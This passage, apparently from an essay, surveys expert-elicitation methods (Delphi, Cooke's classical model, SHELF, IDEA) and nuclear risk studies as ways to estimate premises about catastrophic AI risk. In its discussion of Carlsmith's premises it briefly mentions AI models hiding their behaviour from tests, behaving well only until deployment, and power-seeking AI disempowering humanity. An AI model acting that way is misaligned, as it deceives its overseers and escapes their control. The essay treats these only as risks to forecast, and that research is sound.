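| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

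Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With them, five were still above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The threshold for catastrophe is much lower than in the existential forecasts. A loss of $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, less than cybercrime alone already costs each year, after experts who tested the survey objected. They say that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

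The experts rated only the risks they said they knew, which makes this one of the few Delphi studies on AI to match judges to questions. But the matching was loose. The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people cannot interpret. Experts needed experience or publications in AI research, governance or risk to qualify, so an economist who had spent a career on unemployment, but not on AI, could not have judged the risk to jobs. The panels therefore consisted of AI specialists who also knew something about weapons, labour markets or the environment, and the leading specialists in those subjects may never have been asked.

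The study also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but the people who claimed to know that risk had rated it only twentieth for severity. This may mean that outsiders overrate the danger, as the case for matching experts to risks would predict. But concern about a risk is different from an estimate of its severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people.

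The main paper doesn't measure how far the experts' final answers had moved since September, though someone could work this out from the public data. Any such measure would need careful interpretation, because the survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, so experts could leave them unchanged without thinking again. In the final answers, the experts mostly agreed on the highest and lowest ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and differed on those in the middle. On severity, they remained sharply divided over how much probability to give to catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

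The results also cannot simply be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the same events could drive several risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the study's risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely one, about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn readers not to infer one.

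### One premise or a whole chain

Delphi suits a premise that belongs mainly to one field. If the panel on Carlsmith's third premise is made up of people who train and test AI models, its members can check one another's reasons. When one of them writes that a certain test has already detected a model hiding its behaviour, the others know what the test involves and how much it proves, so they have a good reason to change their answers.

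When a panel judges a whole chain of premises, most of the reasons each panellist reads come from other fields. An economist who reads that a system might behave well until deployment cannot assess the claim and can only trust it or ignore it, which is the problem that Hardwig and Nguyen described. Anonymity makes this harder, because the economist does not know whether the reason came from someone who designs tests for such behaviour or from another economist. The easiest course is then to follow the group's median. Labelling each reason with its author's field, but not their name, would give panellists some idea of whom to believe, though they still could not judge the reason themselves.

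Giving each premise its own panel avoids this, but it leads to the kind of mismatches that Gordon and Helmer found between their panels. One remedy would be to add a round in which each panel reads the results and assumptions of the panels that judged earlier premises. The panel on Carlsmith's fifth premise, for instance, has to know what the fourth panel counted as a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI. A single dramatic attack and many small thefts over ten years could both reach that total, but humanity's chances of stopping what came next would be very different.

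## Structured expert elicitation

The quartiles in a Delphi study show how far the panellists disagree, but not how unsure each one is. The median also gives a careful specialist and a careless one equal weight. Structured expert elicitation addresses the first problem by asking each expert for a range as well as a best guess. Some versions address the second by testing the experts on questions with known answers.

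### Asking for a range

The most common format asks an expert for three estimates of an unknown quantity: the 5th percentile, which the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being above the true value; the median, which has a 50% chance; and the 95th percentile, which has a 95% chance. The 5th and 95th percentiles mark a 90% range. Some premises fit this format well. For example, Carlsmith's fourth premise requires power-seeking AI to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. A specialist could assume the earlier premises are true and give percentiles for the damage. If their 95th percentile were $1 trillion, they would be giving the premise a 5% chance.

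Experts often state ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning that the true answers fell inside their ranges about as often as the experts had implied.

Organisers can also spoil good ranges by combining them badly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps half of the probability near each expert's range. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of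 their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number, 200.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s.

1. The organisers write the test questions, called seed questions, from the experts' field.
2. Each expert privately gives the three percentiles for every seed question and for the target questions, whose answers nobody knows.
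3. The organisers use the seed questions to calculate a calibration score and an information score for each expert.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.
5. They average the experts' distributions for the target questions using these weights.

The calibration score depends on where the true answers fall. An expert's three percentiles create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *pₖ* the expected share for bin *k*, and *sₖ* the share that actually fell there. The test statistic is

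T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where an empty bin counts as zero. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Organisers read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical table. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

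The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *rₖ* is the share of this interval that bin *k* covers, the score for the question is

I = the sum over the four bins of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

and the organisers average it over the seed questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero.

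Suppose that three experts answer ten seed questions, one of which asks how many papers on some topic appeared at a conference. Expert A gives percentile values of 10, 50 and 90, B gives 40, 55 and 70, and C gives 100, 105 and 110. The true answer is 60. The interval runs from 10 to 110, which the extension widens to 0 to 120. A's bins cover 10, 40, 40 and 30 of these 120 units, which gives an information score of 0.16. B scores 0.95 and C scores 1.98, although C's narrow range is far from the true answer. The table shows invented results for all ten questions, with a cutoff of 0.01.

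| Expert | True answers in each bin | T | Calibration | Average information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.166 | 35% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3.56 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.314 | 65% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 0% |

For B, the four terms in the sum are 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45), 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) and 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05). They add up to 0.178, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 3.56. A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 or 4.5 answers in each bin and the counts must be whole numbers.

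B gets more weight than A because B's ranges are five times as informative, which outweighs A's better calibration. C would get less than 1% of the weight even without a cutoff. Suppose the target question is whether some quantity will pass a danger level, and the distributions from A, B and C imply chances of 30%, 10% and 80%. The weighted average is 17%, and the simple average is 40%.

Organisers often choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This can leave only one or two experts with any weight.

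### SHELF

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). SHELF uses no seed questions, and the experts themselves agree on the final distribution. The University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty* outlines the process.

1. A facilitator collects the relevant evidence, and the experts study it.
2. Each expert makes private judgments. In the quartile method, the expert names the median and then the values that split each half into two equally likely parts. The tertile method asks for values that make three equally likely parts. In the roulette method, the expert places chips in the columns of a grid to build a rough picture of the distribution.
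3. The facilitator shows everyone the individual distributions, and the experts discuss why they differ.
4. The group agrees on a few probabilities, such as the chance that the quantity is below a certain value.
5. The facilitator fits a curve to these probabilities, shows the group what it implies, and lets them adjust it.

In step 4 the experts don't have to agree with one another. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has followed the whole discussion and has no stake in it. The group decides what this person would reasonably believe, so an expert can accept the final distribution while still holding a different view.

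SHELF suits a premise whose evidence the experts can examine together. But it reintroduces the open discussion that Delphi's designers wanted to avoid, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator. SHELF's documentation is meant to let an untrained facilitator run a competent session, but following it does not show whether the group's distribution is accurate.

### IDEA

The name of the IDEA protocol stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes it as a distillation of the most useful steps from existing protocols for work in ecology and conservation. Experts first investigate a question and privately answer it in four parts:

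1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order matters because people who start with a best estimate tend to set the limits too close to it. When the answer is itself a probability, organisers usually ask only the first three questions.

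Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to make them comparable. For example, an expert might give a lower limit of 20, an upper limit of 60 and a best estimate of 30, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 30 − 10 × 1.5 = 15, and the upper limit becomes 30 + 30 × 1.5 = 75. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the range grows in proportion to confidence.

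The experts then see how their answers compare with the others' and discuss the differences with a facilitator. They don't have to agree. Each one privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these, usually with equal weights. IDEA can also be run remotely at low cost, and researchers have since used it to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

There is little evidence on which of these protocols is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the choices an organiser must make and found that almost all the usual recommendations lacked empirical support. It recommends prioritising subject knowledge over training in probability when choosing experts, and asking about quantities they might observe directly. Few premises about future AI systems concern such quantities.

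### Does performance weighting work?

The classical model has the most data behind it, because every study that uses it records experts' answers to seed questions, which have known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a database of 45 studies up to 2006 and adds 33 later ones. In the later studies, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 seed questions, and the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

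Performance weighting had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in all but one of the 33 studies. But the organisers had set the weights with the same seed questions used for scoring, so the weights were bound to suit those questions. The best test would use the target questions, but their answers usually stay unknown for years, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the others.

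In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method encourages experts to report their honest beliefs on each question, and whether its weights perform well on questions that weren't used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about 21% of the time.

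Cooke objected that removing one question biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they give each side 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives tails only 32%. The tester then scores this forecast on the removed tail. Removing any other toss has the same effect, because it favours whichever expert predicted that result badly.

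Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions of 13 large studies in half and used each half to set the experts' weights for the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more successes. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, which is still small. The two halves of each study share the same experts, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

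Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weighting did better in 42. Eggstaff and colleagues analysed older studies and found that it did better in 45 of 62. One analysis by other researchers found no significant difference, but Colson and Cooke point out that it used the remove-one method and that its figures differ from those produced by the standard software.

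Performance weighting's wins come from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, equal weighting was slightly better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting made up for this with much higher information scores. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A narrower range is valuable to someone who has to act on a forecast, but less so to someone who worries about unlikely disasters, because it could leave out the outcomes that matter most.

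The data also cover best guesses, where averaging experts' medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of performance weighting and 1.46 times the error of averaging their distributions with equal weights. (The paper at one point calls the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of 39%.) The ratio of these two figures implies that equal weighting's errors were only about 13% larger than those of performance weighting. Most of the gain over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions, which requires no seed questions.

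Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They randomly shuffled each question's answers among the members of a panel and recalculated everyone's scores. If nobody had any lasting skill, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But the best experts in the real panels scored much higher, and the gaps between members were much wider, than chance would produce. Some experts are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty, at least on the seed questions in their field.

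Clemen's question about honesty is harder to settle. With a cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe, and ten seed questions are too few to count as a long run. Cooke also argued against the alternative of scoring each answer separately, as the Brier score does. In his example, two forecasters give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it always rains on days given more than 50% and never on days given less, yet has the better Brier score (about 0.08 against 0.17). But the second forecaster also separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, which calibration does not reward.

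### Ice sheets and sea level

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) resembles an AI forecast in that it concerns the distant future, the models are incomplete, and the largest risks come from processes that no one has observed at full scale.

In early 2018, 13 experts met for two days in Washington and nine met near London. The organisers had chosen them for their recent publications and projects. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, the experts estimated ice gains from snowfall and losses from surface runoff and from discharge into the ocean. They did this for two levels of warming (2°C and 5°C by 2100) and four dates up to 2300, giving three percentiles for each of the 72 quantities. They also answered 16 seed questions. One seed question from an earlier study was how much mass per square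 metre Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

The experts could discuss the questions but answered in private. On the second day they saw the preliminary results and could revise their answers, though few did.

The organisers also asked how the quantities were linked, such as how likely Greenland's runoff was to be above an expert's median for it if discharge was above its own median. They repeated the question for the 95th percentile, because extreme melting might have a common cause even if ordinary variations do not. Including these links raised the estimates by about 15%. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for the three ice sheets together was 966 cm. Treating the ice sheets as independent would have given 823 cm, and adding their separate 95th percentiles would have given 1,208 cm.

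The experts' calibration scores spanned seven orders of magnitude. The cutoff with the best combined score would have given weight to only two experts. The organisers instead chose a cutoff of 0.01, which gave weight to eight, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, so that both groups would be represented. The table shows the resulting forecasts for 2100. The totals include estimates from existing models for other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water.

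| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 90% range | Total rise, median | Total rise, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm | 69 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm | 111 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

For the hotter scenario, the upper end of the experts' "likely" range for the ice sheets was almost three times the figure in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should allow for a total rise of more than two metres this century. The IPCC's next report, in 2021, drew on the study for its low-confidence, high-end projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of one of these projections as 1.61 metres, compared with 1.74 metres in the experts' hotter scenario. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving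 the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) identified surface melting in Greenland and how well Antarctica's floating ice shelves will hold back the glaciers behind them as dominant sources of uncertainty for this century.

The study also shows that experts can misunderstand what they are asked to estimate. Two experts misread the questionnaire, so the organisers removed the affected answers. Another four counted all the ice that would flow past the coast as discharge, including ice already below sea level, which does not raise the sea when it floats off. One of the four had a large weight, and the organisers had to correct that expert's figures with an ice-sheet model. Such mistakes matter more when a few experts have most of the weight.

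The published dispute concerns a smaller 2013 study by two of the same researchers. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal criticised its weighting and proposed a "consensus distribution" to represent all the experts. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that the critics had misunderstood the weights, which came from seed questions and not from the experts' ratings of their own expertise. They also showed that the consensus distribution amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, the mistake in the example of the ranges 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. On the seed questions from 33 studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the calibration of this averaging in 18 studies.

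But performance weighting did not do well in the 2013 study either, scoring 12% below equal weighting in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation. In a follow-up with the same panel, equal weighting gave a median sea-level rise of 58 cm from the ice sheets for 3°C of warming by 2100. Performance weighting gave 31 cm and relied on two of the nine experts. With only 11 seed questions, the cross-validation is too noisy to show that equal weighting was right, but it gave no reason to prefer the lower forecast.

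### Where elicitation fails

Expert elicitation can also fail for reasons unrelated to how experts are weighted. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations for decades, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. His 2014 paper on the use and abuse of the method describes other problems. One is relying on words instead of numbers. When members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the probabilities they attached to "likely" in judging whether a substance causes cancer, their minimum values differed by a factor of 10,000. Another is overconfidence, which persists even among experts who have heard about it.

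Morgan also warns against combining experts who disagree about how the world works. If a panel split into the two groups that Field found, one seeing AI as a tool and the other as an agent, averaging their answers would produce a view that nobody holds. Reporting each group's answers separately and explaining what they disagree about is more useful.

### Seed questions for AI premises

The classical model needs seed questions similar enough to the target question that skill at one indicates skill at the other. Glaciologists can find them because they measure glaciers every year. Seed questions are harder to find for some of Carlsmith's premises than for others. Firms' spending on AI systems could provide them for the second premise, on incentives, and unpublished results of safety tests could provide them for the third. The fifth premise, that AI systems will go on to disempower humanity,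 has no precedent. Questions about how quickly people contained past epidemics or computer worms are about the closest available, and an expert who answered them well might still be no better at judging the premise. The sixth premise is partly a moral question, so nobody can write seed questions with agreed answers for it.

Specialists also tend to know the published results in their field, so many good questions have to be about the near future. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes one way to do this. In its trial, 76 people in eight groups remotely estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the estimates once the events had happened. Organisers of an AI panel could ask about test results or incident counts due in the next few months. But a forecaster who is good at predicting the next six months may not be good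 at predicting 2070.

Questions about AI are also likely to depend on each other. If ten seed questions ask about scores on ten benchmarks and AI improves faster than expected, every true answer may land in an expert's top bin. The calibration score treats the questions as independent, so it counts this one surprise as ten separate mistakes. In simulations with linked questions, Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that a test that should fail 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo's corrected scores remove most of the unfair failures in simulation, but the results for individual experts depend on how the analyst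 models the links. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

The number of seed questions required is a further obstacle. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the classical model probably needs more than ten to work well, and notes that the main drawback of adding more is the time experts spend answering them. A review of six premises, with a separate panel for each as in some studies of nuclear safety, would then need more than sixty questions across several fields. Bosse and colleagues built a system in 2026 that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically, which could reduce this work. But they designed it to test AI models, and somebody would still have to check that its questions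 were relevant to each premise.

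## Separate panels for separate steps in nuclear and earthquake risk

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have given the separate steps of a risk argument to different specialists. As in AI forecasting, they had no past cases to count, because no commercial reactor of the usual American design had ever melted down. But they knew roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, so they split a meltdown into smaller failures.

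### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a mishap and follows what could happen next. Analysts get the probabilities for its branches from fault trees, which start with a failure and work backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid about once in ten years. Its two backup generators must then run the cooling pumps. If both generators fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats. These figures are invented.

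The fault tree covers the generators. Each one fails if it doesn't start (2%) or is under repair (1%), so about 3% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that both generators are out is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. But both draw fuel from one tank, and there is a 0.1% chance that the fuel is contaminated. The total chance of losing backup power is therefore about 0.19%. The event tree then has three steps:

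1. The grid fails: 0.1 times a year.
2. Backup power fails: 0.0019.
3. The staff do not restore power in time: 0.2.

The product is 0.000038, or about one meltdown in 26,000 years. Without the shared tank, it would be about one in 56,000 years. Engineers call a problem like the contaminated fuel a common cause because it disables several safeguards that look independent.

As with Carlsmith's premises, each probability in the event tree is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A storm that brings down the grid may also block the roads that repair crews need, so whoever judges step 3 has to consider the conditions in which the grid fails. EDF Energy describes software that joins fault trees to event trees and handles dependencies between sequences automatically, but it only covers links that analysts have put into the model.

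### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a meeting that March between Rasmussen and Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, who doubted whether anyone yet knew how to do such a study. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

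The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the work in 1975 and published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (one in 4,000 to one in 100,000). Rasmussen's team then estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather and population data. In the executive summary, the team compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites, and said it was unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much.

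Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty.

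Lewis and colleagues did not object to the use of judgment. Engineers had supplied Rasmussen's team with probabilities only for individual steps, usually ones they had experience with, and nobody on the team had estimated the probability of a core melt directly. Lewis and colleagues compared the engineers to people who bet on horses, whose odds match race results very well over time. They were more worried about steps that nobody had any experience of, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core, and wanted analysts to mark these clearly. Carlsmith's fifth premise, the disempowerment of humanity, is also a step that nobody has experienced.

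### What the Lewis review found

The worst calculation concerned a common cause. Control rods stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core, and the team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to do so. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would fail together once in a million (10⁻⁶). The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used the geometric mean:

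√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound absurd, since nobody believed the rods were fully independent, and saw no reason to place the answer midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. For data this thin, they recommended giving a sensible range and carrying it through the rest of the calculation.

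The team had also misjudged a real accident. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems at once. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. The team assumed that valves fail at random times and calculated a 63% chance that those four could have failed sooner. But the four shared an air supply, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. Anyone who knew how the valves worked could have corrected this, so specialists are useful for recognizing what kind of problem a step involves, as well as for estimating its probability.

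Lewis and colleagues found, however, that the eminent doctors, geneticists and biologists who advised the team on the effects of radiation did not cover the full range of scholarly opinion, so the group's stated uncertainty was too narrow. They thought respectable estimates of the number of cancers went up to about five times the study's figure, and certainly no more than ten times.

Outsiders could not easily find such mistakes, because they could not follow a calculation from start to finish. The reviewers called the report "inscrutable". Even the industry's side agreed that the range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. (EPRI is the research institute of the US electricity industry.)

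### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. On 28 March, a cooling pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but it appeared closed on the control panel. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

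Rasmussen's team had been right about the type of accident. Before the study, most safety work had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and human error mattered more. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect this finding. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the NRC's historian, the accident rescued a method that the agency had just disowned.

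But the trees did not contain the actual sequence. In a 2016 history, the NRC acknowledges that the study had no case in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misread a meter. Rasmussen's team had analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred, and the one of the two most like Three Mile Island was of a different make. The American Nuclear Society notes that the plant's own safety analysis also left out very small leaks, and that the plant behaves quite differently when a relief valve sticks open than in the leaks the analysis did include. Valves like this one had already stuck open nine times at plants from Three Mile Island's manufacturer, which had not told its customers. Somebody therefore knew about the missing branch, but to learn of it the analysts would have had to ask the people who ran and repaired the reactors.

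One accident tests the estimate of one in 20,000 less well. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, the study implied a 2% chance of a core melt in that time, or 10% at the top of its stated range. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low. However, the melted fuel at Three Mile Island never left the reactor vessel, so the accident was milder than most of the core melts in the study.

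Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said in the 2016 history that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That seems right for failures that begin inside a plant. In 1978 the reviewers had been much less convinced by the study's claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. At Fukushima in 2011, the emergency generators started after the earthquake, but a tsunami then knocked out the power supply and three reactors melted down.

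### NUREG-1150

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Critics faulted the use of experts in the 1987 first draft, so the project rebuilt that process before the final version appeared in December 1990. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles behind the new process, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting everything.

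The project sent the questions that mattered most and had the least data to seven panels of outside experts. Its own staff judged other issues, as the NRC documented in a separate part of the results.

| Stage of the accident | Panels | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the core | 2 | Will the seals on the coolant pumps leak if their own cooling fails? |
| Melting and its effects | 3 | How far will the pressure in the containment building rise when molten fuel breaks out of the vessel? |
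| Strength of the building | 1 | At what pressure will the containment building fail? |
| Release of radioactive material | 1 | How much of the material in the fuel will escape? |

Each panel followed the same steps.

1. Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express their uncertainty as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence.
2. The project's staff presented the evidence on each question and suggested a way to break it down. The rise in pressure, for example, depends on how much molten fuel is thrown out, how finely it breaks up and how much hydrogen burns. Experts could change the breakdown or replace it.
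3. The experts prepared their own analyses and then met again to present them. Nobody asked them to agree.
4. Each expert gave probabilities in a private interview with someone trained in elicitation and someone who knew the technical subject.
5. The staff put each expert's partial answers back together, averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and let each expert check the record of their own judgments.

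In the student experiments of the 1970s, people who made their own splits did somewhat worse than people given ready-made ones. NUREG-1150's experts had a ready-made split and enough knowledge to improve it, which may be the better arrangement. This arrangement also let experts on the same panel hold different theories of how something happens, as long as they all estimated the same quantity.

The panels needed to pass on full distributions. Suppose the panel on melting thinks the pressure will reach 4, 6 or 8 units with equal probability, and the panel on the building thinks the building will fail at 5, 7 or 9, also with equal probability. If each panel passed on only its middle value, the pressure would be 6 and the strength 7, so the building would appear to hold. But pressure exceeds strength in three of the nine equally likely pairs, so the chance of failure is a third. Neither panel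 judged that probability or could have done so alone.

The staff did this on a much larger scale. They drew one value from every distribution, traced the accident to its effects on the public, and repeated this with new draws until they had a distribution for the overall risk. They could also see which panel's uncertainty contributed most to the overall uncertainty. The estimated risks were similar to those of 1975 but somewhat lower. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the formal process for eliciting and documenting judgments as one of the study's major contributions.

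In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission extended the practice to what happens after a radioactive release, with eight panels on subjects such as the spread of the plume, the food chain and late health effects. The computer models needed parameters that no expert could observe, so the organisers asked about things someone could measure in principle, such as the concentration of a substance at a certain distance downwind. They then worked backwards to parameter values that would produce the experts' answers. This is a good way to connect two panels when the second needs a quantity that the first cannot estimate directly.

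### The SSHAC levels

NUREG-1150 left a disagreement about earthquake hazard unresolved. Two teams, one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one at EPRI, had used expert panels to estimate the hazard for plants in the eastern United States. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the average estimate of core damage from earthquakes was about five times higher with Livermore's figures than with EPRI's. In Livermore's study, one of the five ground-motion experts had a large influence on the average.

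The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz, to find out why. In 1997 it reported that the main pitfalls in such studies come more from how organisers handle the experts than from the science, and it described four levels of effort for these studies.

| Level | Who forms the judgment | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator | Reviews the literature and draws on experience |
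| 2 | A technical integrator | Also contacts specialists who hold particular views or data |
| 3 | A technical integrator or team | Also brings those specialists together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts, each with a model | A facilitator runs the workshops, challenges the experts and combines their models |

The committee also separated the roles of proponent and evaluator. A proponent argues for a particular model, usually their own. An evaluator weighs all the models and tries to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold. Experts on a Level 4 panel have to stop being proponents and act as evaluators, which is close to what SHELF later asked for with its impartial observer. This makes one panellist's favourite theory less likely to decide the result, as long as the facilitator can hold people to the role.

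### PEGASOS

The Swiss nuclear regulator wanted better earthquake estimates for the country's four nuclear power plant sites, and the operators paid for a Level 4 study called PEGASOS. It ran from about 2000 to 2004 under Nagra, the Swiss organisation for radioactive waste disposal. According to a talk at the ICTP (2005), a physics institute in Trieste, PEGASOS was the second Level 4 study in the world, after one for the Yucca Mountain waste site, and the first for existing plants.

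PEGASOS had 21 experts in three separate groups:

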